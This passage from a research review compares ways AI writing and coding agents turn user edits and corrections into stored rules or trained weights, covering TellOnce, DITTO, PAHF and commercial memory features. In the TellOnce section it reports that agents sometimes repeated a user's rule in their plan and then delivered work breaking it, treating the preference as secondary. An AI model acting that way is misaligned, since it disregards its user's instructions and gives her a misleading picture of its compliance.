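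With simulated users, this approach was not the best in any of the four main settings, but even in its worst setting it needed only 0.16 more changes per word of the draft than the best method. The largest gap was also 0.16 for the combined loss, compared with 0.58 for imitation alone and 0.87 for ranking alone. The order stayed the same when a different language model played the user. So combining methods mainly protects against choosing a bad one, but the person has to do some extra editing while the agent finds out which model suits them.

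### Written rules compared with trained weights

No study covered here gives the same model the same demonstrations, once as written rules and once as training data. The comparison has to draw on separate experiments:

| | Written rules | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person read what the agent learned? | Yes, sentence by sentence | No, she can only judge the texts it writes |
| How does she correct it? | She changes or deletes a sentence | She changes the training texts and trains again |
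| How much data does it need? | CIPHER starts with one edit, and PREDICT's writing tests used five texts per user | DITTO used four to seven texts, and Misra and colleagues used at least 10,000 edits per task |
| What happens with a new model? | She can reuse the rules, though they may work less well | She has to train again, if the provider allows it |

DITTO shows that training doesn't always need a lot of data, so the stronger argument for written rules is that they are easier to correct. If a trained model hedges too little in flood notes, the analyst can add a flood note to the demonstrations and retrain. Retraining takes about 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, but she can't see what the model has learned until she reads several new notes.

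A preference agent falls between the two. The analyst can read the rules it has written for a note and delete a bad one before the large model starts. But the tendency to write that rule is in the small model's weights, so the agent may write it again for the next note. Her correction would last only if the agent stored it separately.

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the person's style. When Shaikh and colleagues tested one student's model on programming problems, the share it solved at the first attempt had fallen from 31% to 13%. Sometimes the model refused and wrote, "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers restored the score to 31% by storing what DITTO had learned in a small add-on and having the original model determine when to use it. This limits when the training applies, but only for the add-on as a whole, so the analyst couldn't use it to switch off one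 habit, such as stating costs plainly, and keep the others.

Written rules are easier to move to a new model, but they don't always work as well there. Shashidhar and colleagues found that rules from GPT-4 guided Llama models less effectively than rules from Llama models did, even though GPT-4's looked clear and thorough. Rules written by expert human annotators led to results 16.8% worse than rules written by the model. The researchers suggest that models and people understand words like "concise" differently. If so, "keep it under 80 words" should transfer better than "be concise", because it leaves less to interpretation. The annotators were not describing their own writing, so the 16.8% gap is weak evidence of how well the analyst could state her own rules.

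A new model may also make an old trained one obsolete. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, trained three small open models on what people in 22 Arab countries consider appropriate behaviour. Another language model rated the results for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, the best trained model scored 4.50, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.91 without this training. A large model can learn national customs from public texts, but the analyst would still have to supply evidence of her own habits, which it can't learn that way. If she stayed with an older model just because it had learned her style, she would miss out on the newer model's better writing.

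The analyst should therefore keep her original notes and edits whichever method her agent uses. A new model can infer rules from them or train on them, but recovering the notes from the existing rules or weights would be much harder.

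## How does a correction to a coding agent become a lasting rule, and is it followed?

A correction in words states at least part of the rule behind it, so the agent's main problems are deciding how long the correction should apply and following it in later work. Coding agents write and run programs over long sessions, so people often have to repeat their corrections. Suppose the analyst uses one to maintain the script that calculates journey times for her notes. It keeps leaving debugging files in her folders, so she types, "Clean up your temporary files before you finish."

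TellOnce, the system from Zhou and colleagues, turns a message like this into a stored rule and, where possible, an automatic check.

### From a message to a stored rule

A language model does the learning in the background while the coding agent carries on working. It takes each message from the user through these steps:

1. It reads the message alone and judges whether it might contain a correction worth keeping. If in doubt, it continues. A message such as "Looks good" ends the process here.
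2. It reads the recent conversation to find out what words like "that" refer to. It then notes what the user rejected, what she still accepts and what she may want in future, with exact quotations from her message as support.
3. It decides whether the requirement is temporary or lasting.
4. If the requirement is lasting, it sets the scope, such as one project or all tasks, along with any conditions and exceptions.
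5. It compares the requirement with the rules already in the library, and reuses, revises, replaces or adds a rule.
6. It tries to write a check that can later show whether the agent followed the rule.

TellOnce treats the interpretation from step 2 as a hypothesis. The model must check it against the user's own words before changing the library, which makes it harder for a guess to become a rule. If she writes "don't do that again" and the model can't identify what "that" refers to, it can look up up to five exact excerpts from the session and try once more. If the behaviour or its scope is still unclear, TellOnce stores nothing.

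The examples in the paper show how much depends on a few words. (A dependency is an outside package of code that a program needs in order to run.)

| What the user types | What TellOnce does |
|---|---|
| "Refactor this file" | Treats it as an ordinary task and stores nothing |
| "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Treats it as a temporary limit and stores nothing |
| "In this project, do not add new dependencies" | Stores a rule for that project |
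| "Be detailed this time" | Leaves her stored preference for concise answers as it was |
| "From now on, be more detailed" | Revises the stored preference |

If the agent stored "be detailed this time" as a rule, it would lose the user's lasting preference for short answers and give her long ones next week. Failing to store a lasting rule does less harm, because she only has to repeat herself. This is a good reason for TellOnce to store nothing when her meaning is unclear. But if she explicitly says something like "in this project", one correction is enough for it to store the rule.

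Step 5 lets TellOnce revise what it has learned, which CIPHER cannot do. When the user adds an exception, TellOnce attaches it to the existing rule instead of storing a separate rule that might conflict with it. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.

### Writing the check

TellOnce treats a rule in one of four ways, depending on how clear it is and how easily a program could test it:

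- If the rule applies everywhere without conditions or exceptions, and a program can compute the answer, it gets a check in ordinary code. A word limit is an example.
- If the rule needs interpretation, a language model does the checking, using written criteria for compliance and violation.
- If the rule is clear but TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, the agent receives it as text only.
- If the meaning is ambiguous, the rule stays inactive and the agent never sees it.

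The correction "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed" would apply, for example, to a comment saying that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The agent passes the check if it rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if it keeps the retry but deletes the reason. If the system has no record of the original comment, the checker returns "unknown", which neither counts as compliance nor triggers a revision.

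A faulty check could make the agent ruin good work, so TellOnce tests each check before using it. A model writes three to nine example cases, including some that comply with the rule, some that break it and at least one to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce then runs the check on every case and activates it only if every result matches. It can revise a failed check up to three times.

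In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and shows them to the agent. It can run checks before an action, after a file change, and before the user receives the reply. If a check fails, TellOnce can block the action or request a revision, and the agent can appeal once per reply by supplying evidence. The user's current instructions override stored rules, so "be detailed this time" still works.

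### How reliable each step is

Zhou and colleagues tested the steps separately. To test the decision to store a rule, they took 24 behaviours from real correction logs and wrote each as an instruction in eight ways, for 192 in total. Some instructions were clearly lasting, some were clearly temporary, and some didn't specify when the behaviour should happen. For the other steps, they used smaller sets of rules and corrections.

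| What the step had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Leave temporary instructions out of the library | 48 of 48 |
| Hold back instructions that don't state when to act | 24 of 24 |
| Store lasting instructions | 113 of 120 |
| Preserve the behaviour, scope and trigger of lasting instructions | 105 of 120 |
| Choose the right kind of update to the library | 15 of 16 |
| Choose the right update and apply it to the right rule | 13 of 16 |
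| Decline to write a check for rules that can't have one | 19 of 19 |
| Produce a working check for rules that can | 8 of 12 |

TellOnce was therefore very good at recognising temporary instructions, at least when the wording made their duration clear, as all eight wordings in the test did. The test doesn't show how TellOnce would handle a request as brief as Kikuta's "no bullet point".

The choice of model also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the decision, scope and trigger right for 160 of the 192 instructions, compared with 175 for Gemma 4 31B and 173 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It held back only 18 of the 24 incomplete instructions, while the other two held back all 24.

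The update test used corrections from three real users, but its 16 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Most mistakes occurred when several stored rules were similar and the model changed the wrong one. Adding unrelated rules did little harm in this test. Even with 497 rules in the library, the model chose the right kind of update in at least 13 of the 16 cases.

A large library caused more trouble when the agent had to select rules for a new task. With 47 rules, TellOnce found 93.3% of those that applied, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, the figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%, so the agent would miss one applicable rule in five even if it had learned every rule correctly.

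Only 8 of the 31 rules in the checking test ended up with a working check. The other 23 could have reached the agent only as text, so whether it followed them would have depended on the agent alone.

### Having a rule and following it

To test compliance, Zhou and colleagues took 32 long transcripts from one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks and removed the preference from each task's prompt. The stored rules and memories came from the other 123 cases. Six models attempted the tasks.

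| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules in structured form, with checking | 70.1% |

Retrieving past corrections helped, and written rules helped more. But selecting the relevant rules made no meaningful difference. The gap was one percentage point, or about two of the 174 results (29 checks on each of six models), so finding the right rule in the list was evidently not the agents' main difficulty. In the failed runs, agents sometimes acknowledged a correction, or even repeated the rule in their plan, and then delivered work that broke it. Sometimes they treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

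The 16-point gain over the relevant rules as text is hard to interpret because the structured condition both makes the rules more precise and adds a checker, and either or both may have helped. For example, the text rule about temporary files is to remove them before stopping. The structured version also specifies that the rule applies to any task that may create files, and that the test is whether any remain in the final workspace. A checker then inspects the workspace. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to give agents the structured rules without the checker.

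All the corrections also came from one person, so differences between users can't affect the comparison. The percentages would probably be different, though, for someone whose rules were easier or harder to follow.

### The main test

The larger experiment measured the process from the first correction to later work. Three simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences, corrected agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without further corrections.

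The researchers used two existing benchmarks, testing 474 questions from ClawArena and 415 travel-planning requests from MemoryArena. ClawArena gives an agent a folder of information that changes over a series of questions. A question counts as a violation if the agent's answer or files break even one applicable preference.

The table shows the percentage of questions with a violation. PGMem, a memory system that stores information about the user in a graph, was the best of the rival methods in every case. "Rules as text" means the agent received the relevant rules TellOnce had learned, but without any checking.

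| Model and test | No memory | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

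Unlike the diagnostic, this experiment gives some idea of what checking adds, because the last two columns use the same learned rules. On ClawArena, checking reduced violations by 15 to 16 points for all three models. The rules alone accounted for 26 of the 42 points of improvement over PGMem for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 3 of 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that doesn't follow written rules well seems to benefit much less from them and to depend more on the checks.

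In travel planning, providing the rules as text already prevented most violations, and checking reduced violations by only another one to three points. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over PGMem there is smaller than the variation between the three users, so it could easily be due to chance.

TellOnce reduced violations while task performance stayed about the same. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78.5% of questions correctly with TellOnce, 77.5% with PGMem, and 77.8% with no memory. In all six settings, TellOnce scored within about 1.6 points of the best alternative.

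The comparison with PGMem isn't entirely even, though. PGMem gave the agent one retrieved passage per request, while TellOnce could give it every rule selected as relevant, so some of the gap may reflect how much information the agent received. TellOnce also made extra model calls to select and check rules, and the other methods didn't get an equal amount of computation.

A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Luna both ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers for violations. The scorer wasn't shown the earlier checks or which method had produced each answer. But if GPT-6 Luna tends to misread a preference in a particular way, TellOnce would have revised its answers to fit that misreading, and the scorer would have counted fewer violations as a result. Having people score a sample of the answers would show how much this affected the results.

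GPT-6 Luna also simulated the users. In a separate test against real corrections from five researchers, the simulation was good at predicting when a person would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only about two-thirds of the time.

Even with full TellOnce, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference on 39% of ClawArena questions. The analyst would still have to check the agent's work, but she would find less to correct.

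Zhou and colleagues also tried feedback about the quality of the work instead of personal preferences. TellOnce learned from 60 programming tasks in SWE-Together, a benchmark in which a user and an agent work on code over several turns. Zhou and colleagues then tested it on 49 new tasks. Before any feedback on the new tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 with TellOnce and 37.0 without it, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38.2 with it and 36.4 without it. These gains are much smaller than those in preference following, perhaps because a lesson about one program often doesn't apply to another.

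### Making the agent prove it

Developers often keep a *rules file*, a text file that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. Before moving to the next step, the agent has to submit evidence that it followed each rule, such as the lines of code involved and a test. The developer can attach a note wherever she dislikes how the agent applied a rule, and at the end of the session a language model uses her notes to refine the rules.

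Over 36 coding sessions, ZORO raised rule following from 51% to 80%. This supports the view that agents comply more when something requires them to check their work. But in the TellOnce experiment, ZORO hardly helped. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it left violations on 100.0% of ClawArena questions and 57.8% of travel requests, about the same as with no memory.

Both results can be right. Ma and colleagues designed ZORO for developers who already have rules and will review how the agent applies them. In the other experiment, ZORO started with no rules and had to build them from corrections, without a developer to refine them. Enforcing the rules in a file can't help if the right rule isn't there.

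### From a code review to a rule

Programmers already write corrections when they review each other's code. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a team at Microsoft that turned these comments into rules for a coding agent. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist before a person reviews the result. If the reviewer points out a mistake that could plausibly happen again elsewhere, an engineer adds a rule to the shared instruction file, which every later session loads.

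Here a person makes the decision that TellOnce leaves to a model, whether a correction is lasting. The team also records where each rule came from. Rule R17 arose when an agent added a component for sending requests between internal services but didn't add it to a security list of permitted connections. Its record contains:

- the scope, which is any new component of this kind;
- the requirement to add the component to the list;
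- the reason, which is that the program's security check will otherwise fail when it runs;
- the matching item on the agent's checklist, number 9;
- the date, 28 February 2026, and the review comment that led to the rule.

This record makes the rule easier to correct later. If the team replaced its security system, someone could see why R17 existed and judge whether it was still needed. A cautious engineer who had only the sentence "add new components to the list" would probably leave the rule in place.

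The team had to fix one conflict between rules. An early rule required the agent to dispose of every resource of a certain type after use, but a later rule prohibited this for connections that another part of the program managed. The team narrowed the scope of the early rule.

In Aggarwal and Ghalaty's study, the number of behavioural rules rose from 5 to 18 over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions. They tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred after the team added a rule against it, across a total of 74 "session-exposures".

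That total overstates the evidence because it counts every later session once for each rule, whether or not the agent had a chance to make the mistake. Some of the 11 sessions were for investigating incidents or reviewing other people's code, so the agent may not have written any code that the rules cover.

The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules. If the rules did nothing and each exposure independently had a 1% chance of a repeated mistake, the chance of seeing none in 74 exposures would be 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%. With a 5% chance per exposure, it would be about 2%. The result is encouraging only if the mistakes would have been fairly common without the rules, and the study doesn't establish that.

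Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group and describe the result as observational. They also report that reviewers spent less time on mechanical errors and style, which made up 14% of comments in 36 reviews. But they give no figure from before the rules, so the 14% isn't evidence of a change. The paper presents human review as the source of the rules, but only 7 of the 18 came from human reviewers. The others came from automated reviewers, the agent's own analysis and errors in the running software.

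Human approval doesn't guarantee a correct rule either. In one published example, the agent had written the test "not A or not B or not C". The paper describes this expression as always true, and the resulting rule requires "not A and not B and not C" instead. But the original is always true only if A, B and C can't all hold at once. If each letter means that a required field on a form is filled in, the original test correctly detects that at least one field is missing. A test that followed the new rule would accept a form with only one of the three fields filled in.

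The team's policy is to add and refine rules but rarely remove them. After four weeks, the instructions came to about 4,800 words, which is manageable. Over a longer period, this policy could cause the problems that programmers described in interviews with Ma and colleagues. The programmers tended to add rules without maintaining the old ones, and one reported that an agent with a bloated file had started applying rules where it shouldn't.

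### When the person changes her mind

A stored rule can be correct for months and then go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* with a method called PAHF, in which the agent can learn from the user both before and after it acts. Before acting, it asks a question if the request is ambiguous and its memory doesn't help. Afterward, it accepts a correction if it made the wrong choice.

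PAHF stores what it learns as short notes. When new information arrives, it looks for the most similar existing note. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, a language model merges the new information with that note, and the result replaces it. Otherwise, PAHF adds a new note. In the paper's example, a user called Kate tells the agent that she likes Coke. The agent brings her Coke again when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. Later her preference changes to coffee, but the agent brings tea based on its stored note, and she has to correct it again.

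The agent had no reason to ask a question on that last occasion, because its memory contained a clear answer. The theory in the paper expresses this as a limit on the expected number of mistakes. If the agent both asks questions and accepts corrections, the number grows no faster than

K + γTm⁻ᵏ.

Here K is the number of times the user's preferences change, T is the number of requests, and γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous. The agent asks up to k questions about each ambiguous request, and each answer divides the number of remaining possibilities by m.

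Suppose the analyst makes 200 requests, 30% of them ambiguous, and each answer halves the possibilities. With two questions per ambiguous request, the second term is 200 × 0.3 × 2⁻² = 15. A third question reduces it to 7.5. These figures aren't predictions, because the formula leaves out constant factors. Additional questions reduce only the second term, not K, the mistakes that follow a change of mind. Without corrections after the fact, the agent could keep making the same mistake for as long as the new preference lasts.

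The formula's guarantee depends on the user correcting the agent the first time it acts on an outdated preference, and on the agent then updating its memory correctly. If the analyst fixes the mistake herself without telling the agent, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The researchers tested PAHF with 40 simulated users who asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and 20 who were shopping online. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, had a learning period and then a test without feedback. The researchers then gave every user a new set of preferences and repeated both steps. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in each test.

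| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the household agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. It relied on its old notes, so it stopped asking. The agent that received only corrections did nearly as well as PAHF in both settings. Questions mainly reduced the mistakes the agent made while it was still learning about a user.

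This suggests that an agent should ask the analyst when it has no information about a preference, but that she shouldn't rely on it to detect when a rule is out of date. The experiment simplifies how people change, because each user's preferences changed once, between two phases. A real person might change one habit at a time and sometimes make an exception.

TellOnce handles exceptions more carefully than PAHF because it distinguishes "this time" from "from now on". PAHF's detector looks for personal information worth storing, so it may still store a one-off request. However, Zhou and colleagues tested updates mainly on isolated corrections, not over long periods of changing preferences. Neither study shows that an agent can follow a gradual change of mind while ignoring exceptions.

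### What current coding agents save

Commercial coding agents have begun to keep notes from corrections without a separate system like TellOnce. According to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, its coding agent Claude Code uses both instruction files, which the user writes, and "auto memory", which the agent writes for itself. Auto memory is on by default in sessions on the user's own computer.

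One of the four kinds of note the agent saves is called "feedback". According to Anthropic, these notes record the user's corrections and the approaches she confirms. Confirmations are useful because the agent would otherwise have to infer from her silence what to keep doing. The agent doesn't save every correction, only information it decides is likely to help in a later conversation. It also skips anything it could find in the code or the instruction files.

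A note's scope depends largely on where the agent saves it. Each project has its own memory folder, and the notes stay on one computer. If the analyst corrects the agent's style while it works on the journey-time script, the agent may make the same mistake in another project. She can write a rule that should apply everywhere in a personal instruction file, which Claude Code loads for all her projects. Anthropic recommends adding a written instruction when the agent makes the same mistake twice, when a code review catches something the agent should have known, or when the user types the same correction again.

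At the start of a conversation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first. The agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent can miss a saved correction that hasn't been loaded. The user can read, edit or delete all of these notes.

OpenAI is more cautious with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Memories*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a feature that is off by default and was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Once a user turns it on, Codex extracts stable preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls from earlier conversations. This happens in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, so a correction may not take effect in the next session. OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits to the memory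 files as the main way of controlling them, and recommends putting rules that must always apply in an instruction file or other project documentation.

Neither company's documentation gives a figure for how often its agent follows saved corrections. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats both instruction files and memory as context and may not follow them strictly, especially when instructions are vague or conflict.

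Zhou and colleagues have released TellOnce as a plugin for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI, but the plugin has less control over the agent than the version in their experiments. In Claude Code, for example, when a language model judges that a reply broke a rule, the plugin can issue a warning to guide the agent later, whereas the experimental version could request a revision before the user saw the reply. The plugin may therefore prevent fewer violations than the experimental version did.

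A script can enforce some rules without relying on the agent. Claude Code supports *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points, such as after each edit to a file. The analyst could use one to delete temporary files at the end of every session, if a script can recognise them. She couldn't use one to enforce "explain why a workaround is needed", because a simple script can't judge an explanation.

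## How faithful are the inferred rules to what the person wants?

A script can make an agent delete its temporary files, and a checker can stop a note that breaks a stored rule. If the rule is wrong, these safeguards only make the agent follow it more reliably. Someone also has to compare the rule with what the person wants. Researchers do this with four different tests, which ask whether an inferred rule:

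- resembles a preference they already know to be the true one;
- makes the agent behave as it would under the true preference;
- has the person's endorsement once she reads it;
- names the reason for her edits, and not a feature that merely accompanies the reason.

Suppose the analyst's true preference is "Put the recommendation first in notes that ask the minister for a decision". So far, every such note has also mentioned money. An agent might infer any of these rules:

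| Inferred rule | Resembles the true preference? | Right behaviour? | Would she endorse it? | Right reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the minister must choose, begin with your advice" | In meaning, but hardly in wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Put the recommendation first in notes that mention money" | Mostly | So far | Perhaps, at a glance | No |
| "Write clear, well-organised notes" | No | No | Yes | No |
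| "Recommendation first, because the minister rarely reads to the end" | Partly | Yes | Not in writing | Yes |

The rule about money has worked only by luck, and it will fail when the minister has to decide something that costs nothing. The analyst would agree to a rule asking for clear, well-organised notes, but the model tries to write those without being told. The remark about the minister's reading habits is accurate and useful, but the analyst doesn't want it in a file that her colleagues might open.

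### Choosing the right preference from a list

Gao and colleagues could test resemblance because they had written the simulated user's preferences themselves. In each round t, they compared CIPHER's phrase fₜ with the true preference for every source of documents. They used BERTScore, which compares texts by the vectors a language model gives their words, so that "brief" and "short" count as similar. A phrase was correct if the closest preference was the one for the document's own source:

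accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ 1{dₜ = argmax_d BERTScore(fₜ, F(d))}

Here dₜ is the source of the document, F(d) is the true preference for source d, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. There are five options to choose from for summaries and four for emails, so guessing would score 0.20 on summaries and 0.25 on emails.

| Version of CIPHER | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: edit cost | Emails: accuracy | Emails: edit cost |
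|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNET, one retrieved preference | 0.520 | 33,926 | 0.435 | 10,781 |
| MPNET, five | 0.478 | 32,974 | 0.467 | 10,058 |
| BERT, one | 0.565 | 37,637 | 0.487 | 12,634 |
| BERT, five | 0.478 | 35,811 | 0.363 | 8,391 |

Every version did better than chance, but even the best matched the wrong preference for more than 40% of summaries and about half of emails. The version that saved the most editing on emails was also the least accurate on them, at 0.363. On both tasks, the most accurate version left the user with the most editing. With only three runs per version, this ordering could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that greater accuracy reduced editing.

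Merging may partly explain this, because a phrase merged from five others tends to be vague. A vague phrase matches any one preference less closely, but it also does less harm when the agent uses it for the wrong kind of document.

Inaccurate rules can also help. One of the agents used for comparison inferred the user's preference from five past edits before each draft. On summaries, the inferred preferences had an accuracy of 0.23, barely better than guessing, yet the agent reduced editing by about 16%.

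On the email task, CIPHER's phrase matched the right preference 48.7% of the time, higher than its retrieval method would suggest. CIPHER retrieved past emails almost at random, and with one retrieved preference it reuses the stored phrase unchanged, so the phrase should match only about a quarter of the time. This may be because the researchers scored the phrase CIPHER inferred after it saw the edit. If so, the score measures how well the model explains an edit it has just seen, which is easier than predicting what the person will want.

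### Why the scores and the editing disagree

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built PLUME, their own writing test, partly because they distrusted these measures. When they tested subsets of the true preferences, the correlation between accuracy and edit distance was −0.35 before adjusting for length. It was −0.40 for summaries but 0.05 for emails, where accuracy was practically unrelated to the amount of editing.

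They blame both measures. The accuracy score can be the same for a partly correct rule as for a fully correct one. In round 20, CIPHER's phrase for paper abstracts was "Concise, conversational summaries with bullet points and emojis." The emojis belong to the true preference for abstracts, but the bullet points belong to the one for Wikipedia pages. The phrase scores 1 if it resembles the preference for abstracts more than any other preference, and 0 otherwise. Several preferences also overlap, since four of the five sources of summaries call for something short, brief or concise.

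Edit distance has a different problem. It varies a lot even between drafts written under the same preference, as the haikus about hot dogs showed. But a language model that rated the same texts against the preference "use a haiku" gave both haikus the top score of 2 and the single-sentence summary −2.

The researchers also reran the original tests with GPT-4o and told each agent where every document came from. On emails, an agent with no preference scored 0.25 for accuracy, because the test always matches a description to one of four options, and an empty description matches the right one a quarter of the time. CIPHER scored 0.07 and PREDICT 0.04, which means their descriptions nearly always resembled a wrong preference more than the right one. Both methods still reduced the edit distance, from 30.5 to 13.6 for CIPHER's better version and to 18.9 for PREDICT. On summaries, CIPHER matched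 the right preference slightly more often than PREDICT (0.79 against 0.73) but left about five times as much editing.

For PLUME, the researchers therefore dropped the multiple choice and used BERTScore directly to compare inferred and true preferences. In the test with subsets of the true preferences, this measure correlated at 0.76 with a language model's ratings of the finished texts.

That figure probably overstates how well BERTScore measures inferred rules. The agents in this test had received parts of the true preference word for word, so a description with more of the right content also had more of the right wording. An inferred rule may express the right content in different words. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of tweet", which look quite different but can produce similar texts.

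### Half the right rules, most of the right behaviour

PREDICT's results show that an agent's behaviour can be only loosely related to how closely the inferred preferences resemble the user's true ones. In the grid world, simulated users collect coloured shapes and their preferences have a fixed form, so the researchers could count matches exactly. Their score is the number of preferences that appear in both the true and the inferred list, divided by the number that appear in either.

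Suppose a user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. The agent correctly infers both likes and the dislike of red, but it misses the dislike of squares and wrongly adds that the user likes green and pentagons. The actual and inferred lists share three of six distinct preferences, so the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5. PREDICT's average overlap was 0.49.

PREDICT's behaviour was better than that suggests. It earned an average reward of 1.40, compared with 2.06 for the oracle and −0.07 for an agent with no preferences, so it achieved about 69% of the possible improvement. The scoring partly explains why the false preferences didn't lower the reward more. The user is neutral about green and pentagons, so collecting a green pentagon doesn't change the reward. The false preferences do harm only when they lead the agent to something like a green square.

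In the writing tests, the version of PREDICT that left compound preferences unsplit matched the truth less well but guided the agent about equally well:

| | Summaries: match with true preferences | Summaries: rating of texts | Emails: match with true preferences | Emails: rating of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences split into parts | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Preferences left whole | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 1.09 |

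BERTScore measures how closely the inferred preferences match the true ones, with identical descriptions scoring 1. The true preferences are lists of short components, so splitting the inferred ones the same way probably makes them look more similar without changing what they tell the agent to do. Another version, which refined its rules only once, had the best match on summaries (0.29) but a text rating of only 0.49.

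In their later work on PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead had a language model compare an inferred preference with a true one. The model rates their similarity from "not at all similar" to "extremely similar", based on how each would affect someone's writing. This should help with rules that differ only in wording, like the analyst's rule about advice. However, the model would have to detect that "notes that mention money" and "notes that ask for a decision" will eventually cover different notes.

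### Who decides what the true rule is?

In these experiments, the true preference is the one the researchers wrote for the simulated user. Gröner and Chiou likewise assigned each simulated editor a single target audience for all 20 articles. Even when Gao and colleagues had people edit drafts, they told the participants which preference to apply. With real users, there is no predefined preference to check the inferred rules against, and those rules can leave out the reason for an edit, as a later section describes.

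The analyst's own account may be an unreliable substitute, because psychologists have long disagreed about how well people know their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". They proposed that someone who explains her own response is mostly judging what would plausibly have caused it, so her explanation is right only when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible.

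*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes a study in which shoppers chose between four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing they were identical. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave position as a reason.

On this view, the analyst should be right about why she moved the recommendation, because its position is easy to notice and plausible to care about. She might be wrong if she edits more heavily when a draft has long paragraphs but explains each change by its content.

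Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended a narrower use of such reports. People can reliably report what they are paying attention to, but they become unreliable when they have to infer a process they never attended to. An agent that asks about the moved recommendation straight after the edit is therefore more likely to get an accurate answer than one that asks a month later why the analyst dislikes hedging.

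Others objected that the 1977 paper left the idea of a mental "process" unclear. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself accepted in 2002 that the paper's claims had gone too far.

More recent experiments have found people's self-knowledge to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices.

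The average correlation per person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

Morris and colleagues criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. Only 40% of their own participants did, while the rest took shortcuts. An experimenter who fits the wrong model to someone's choices may wrongly conclude that the person misreported their reasons.

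The researchers also showed a second group of people every choice another participant had made, and paid them to describe accurately how much weight that participant gave each factor. These observers were still less accurate than the participant herself. An agent that learns from edits is in the observers' position. A language model might be a better observer than a person, but the result suggests that the person making the edits can tell the agent something her edits don't contain.

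*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on training introspection, cautions that accurate reports can come from inference instead of direct awareness. This matters little for the agent, because an accurate answer from the person is equally useful either way.

The bigger limitation is that participants only had to rate nine listed attributes, while the analyst has no list of everything that could matter in a briefing note. She may know that plain costs matter a lot to her but never think to mention them. Self-knowledge also varies with the task. In the study by Lai and colleagues, people gave urgency as their main reason for wanting writing help, although it hardly affected their choices.

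In the DITTO study, people's own prompts did worse than a model trained on their emails. Some participants may have been able to recognise their rules on a list but not to state them unprompted.

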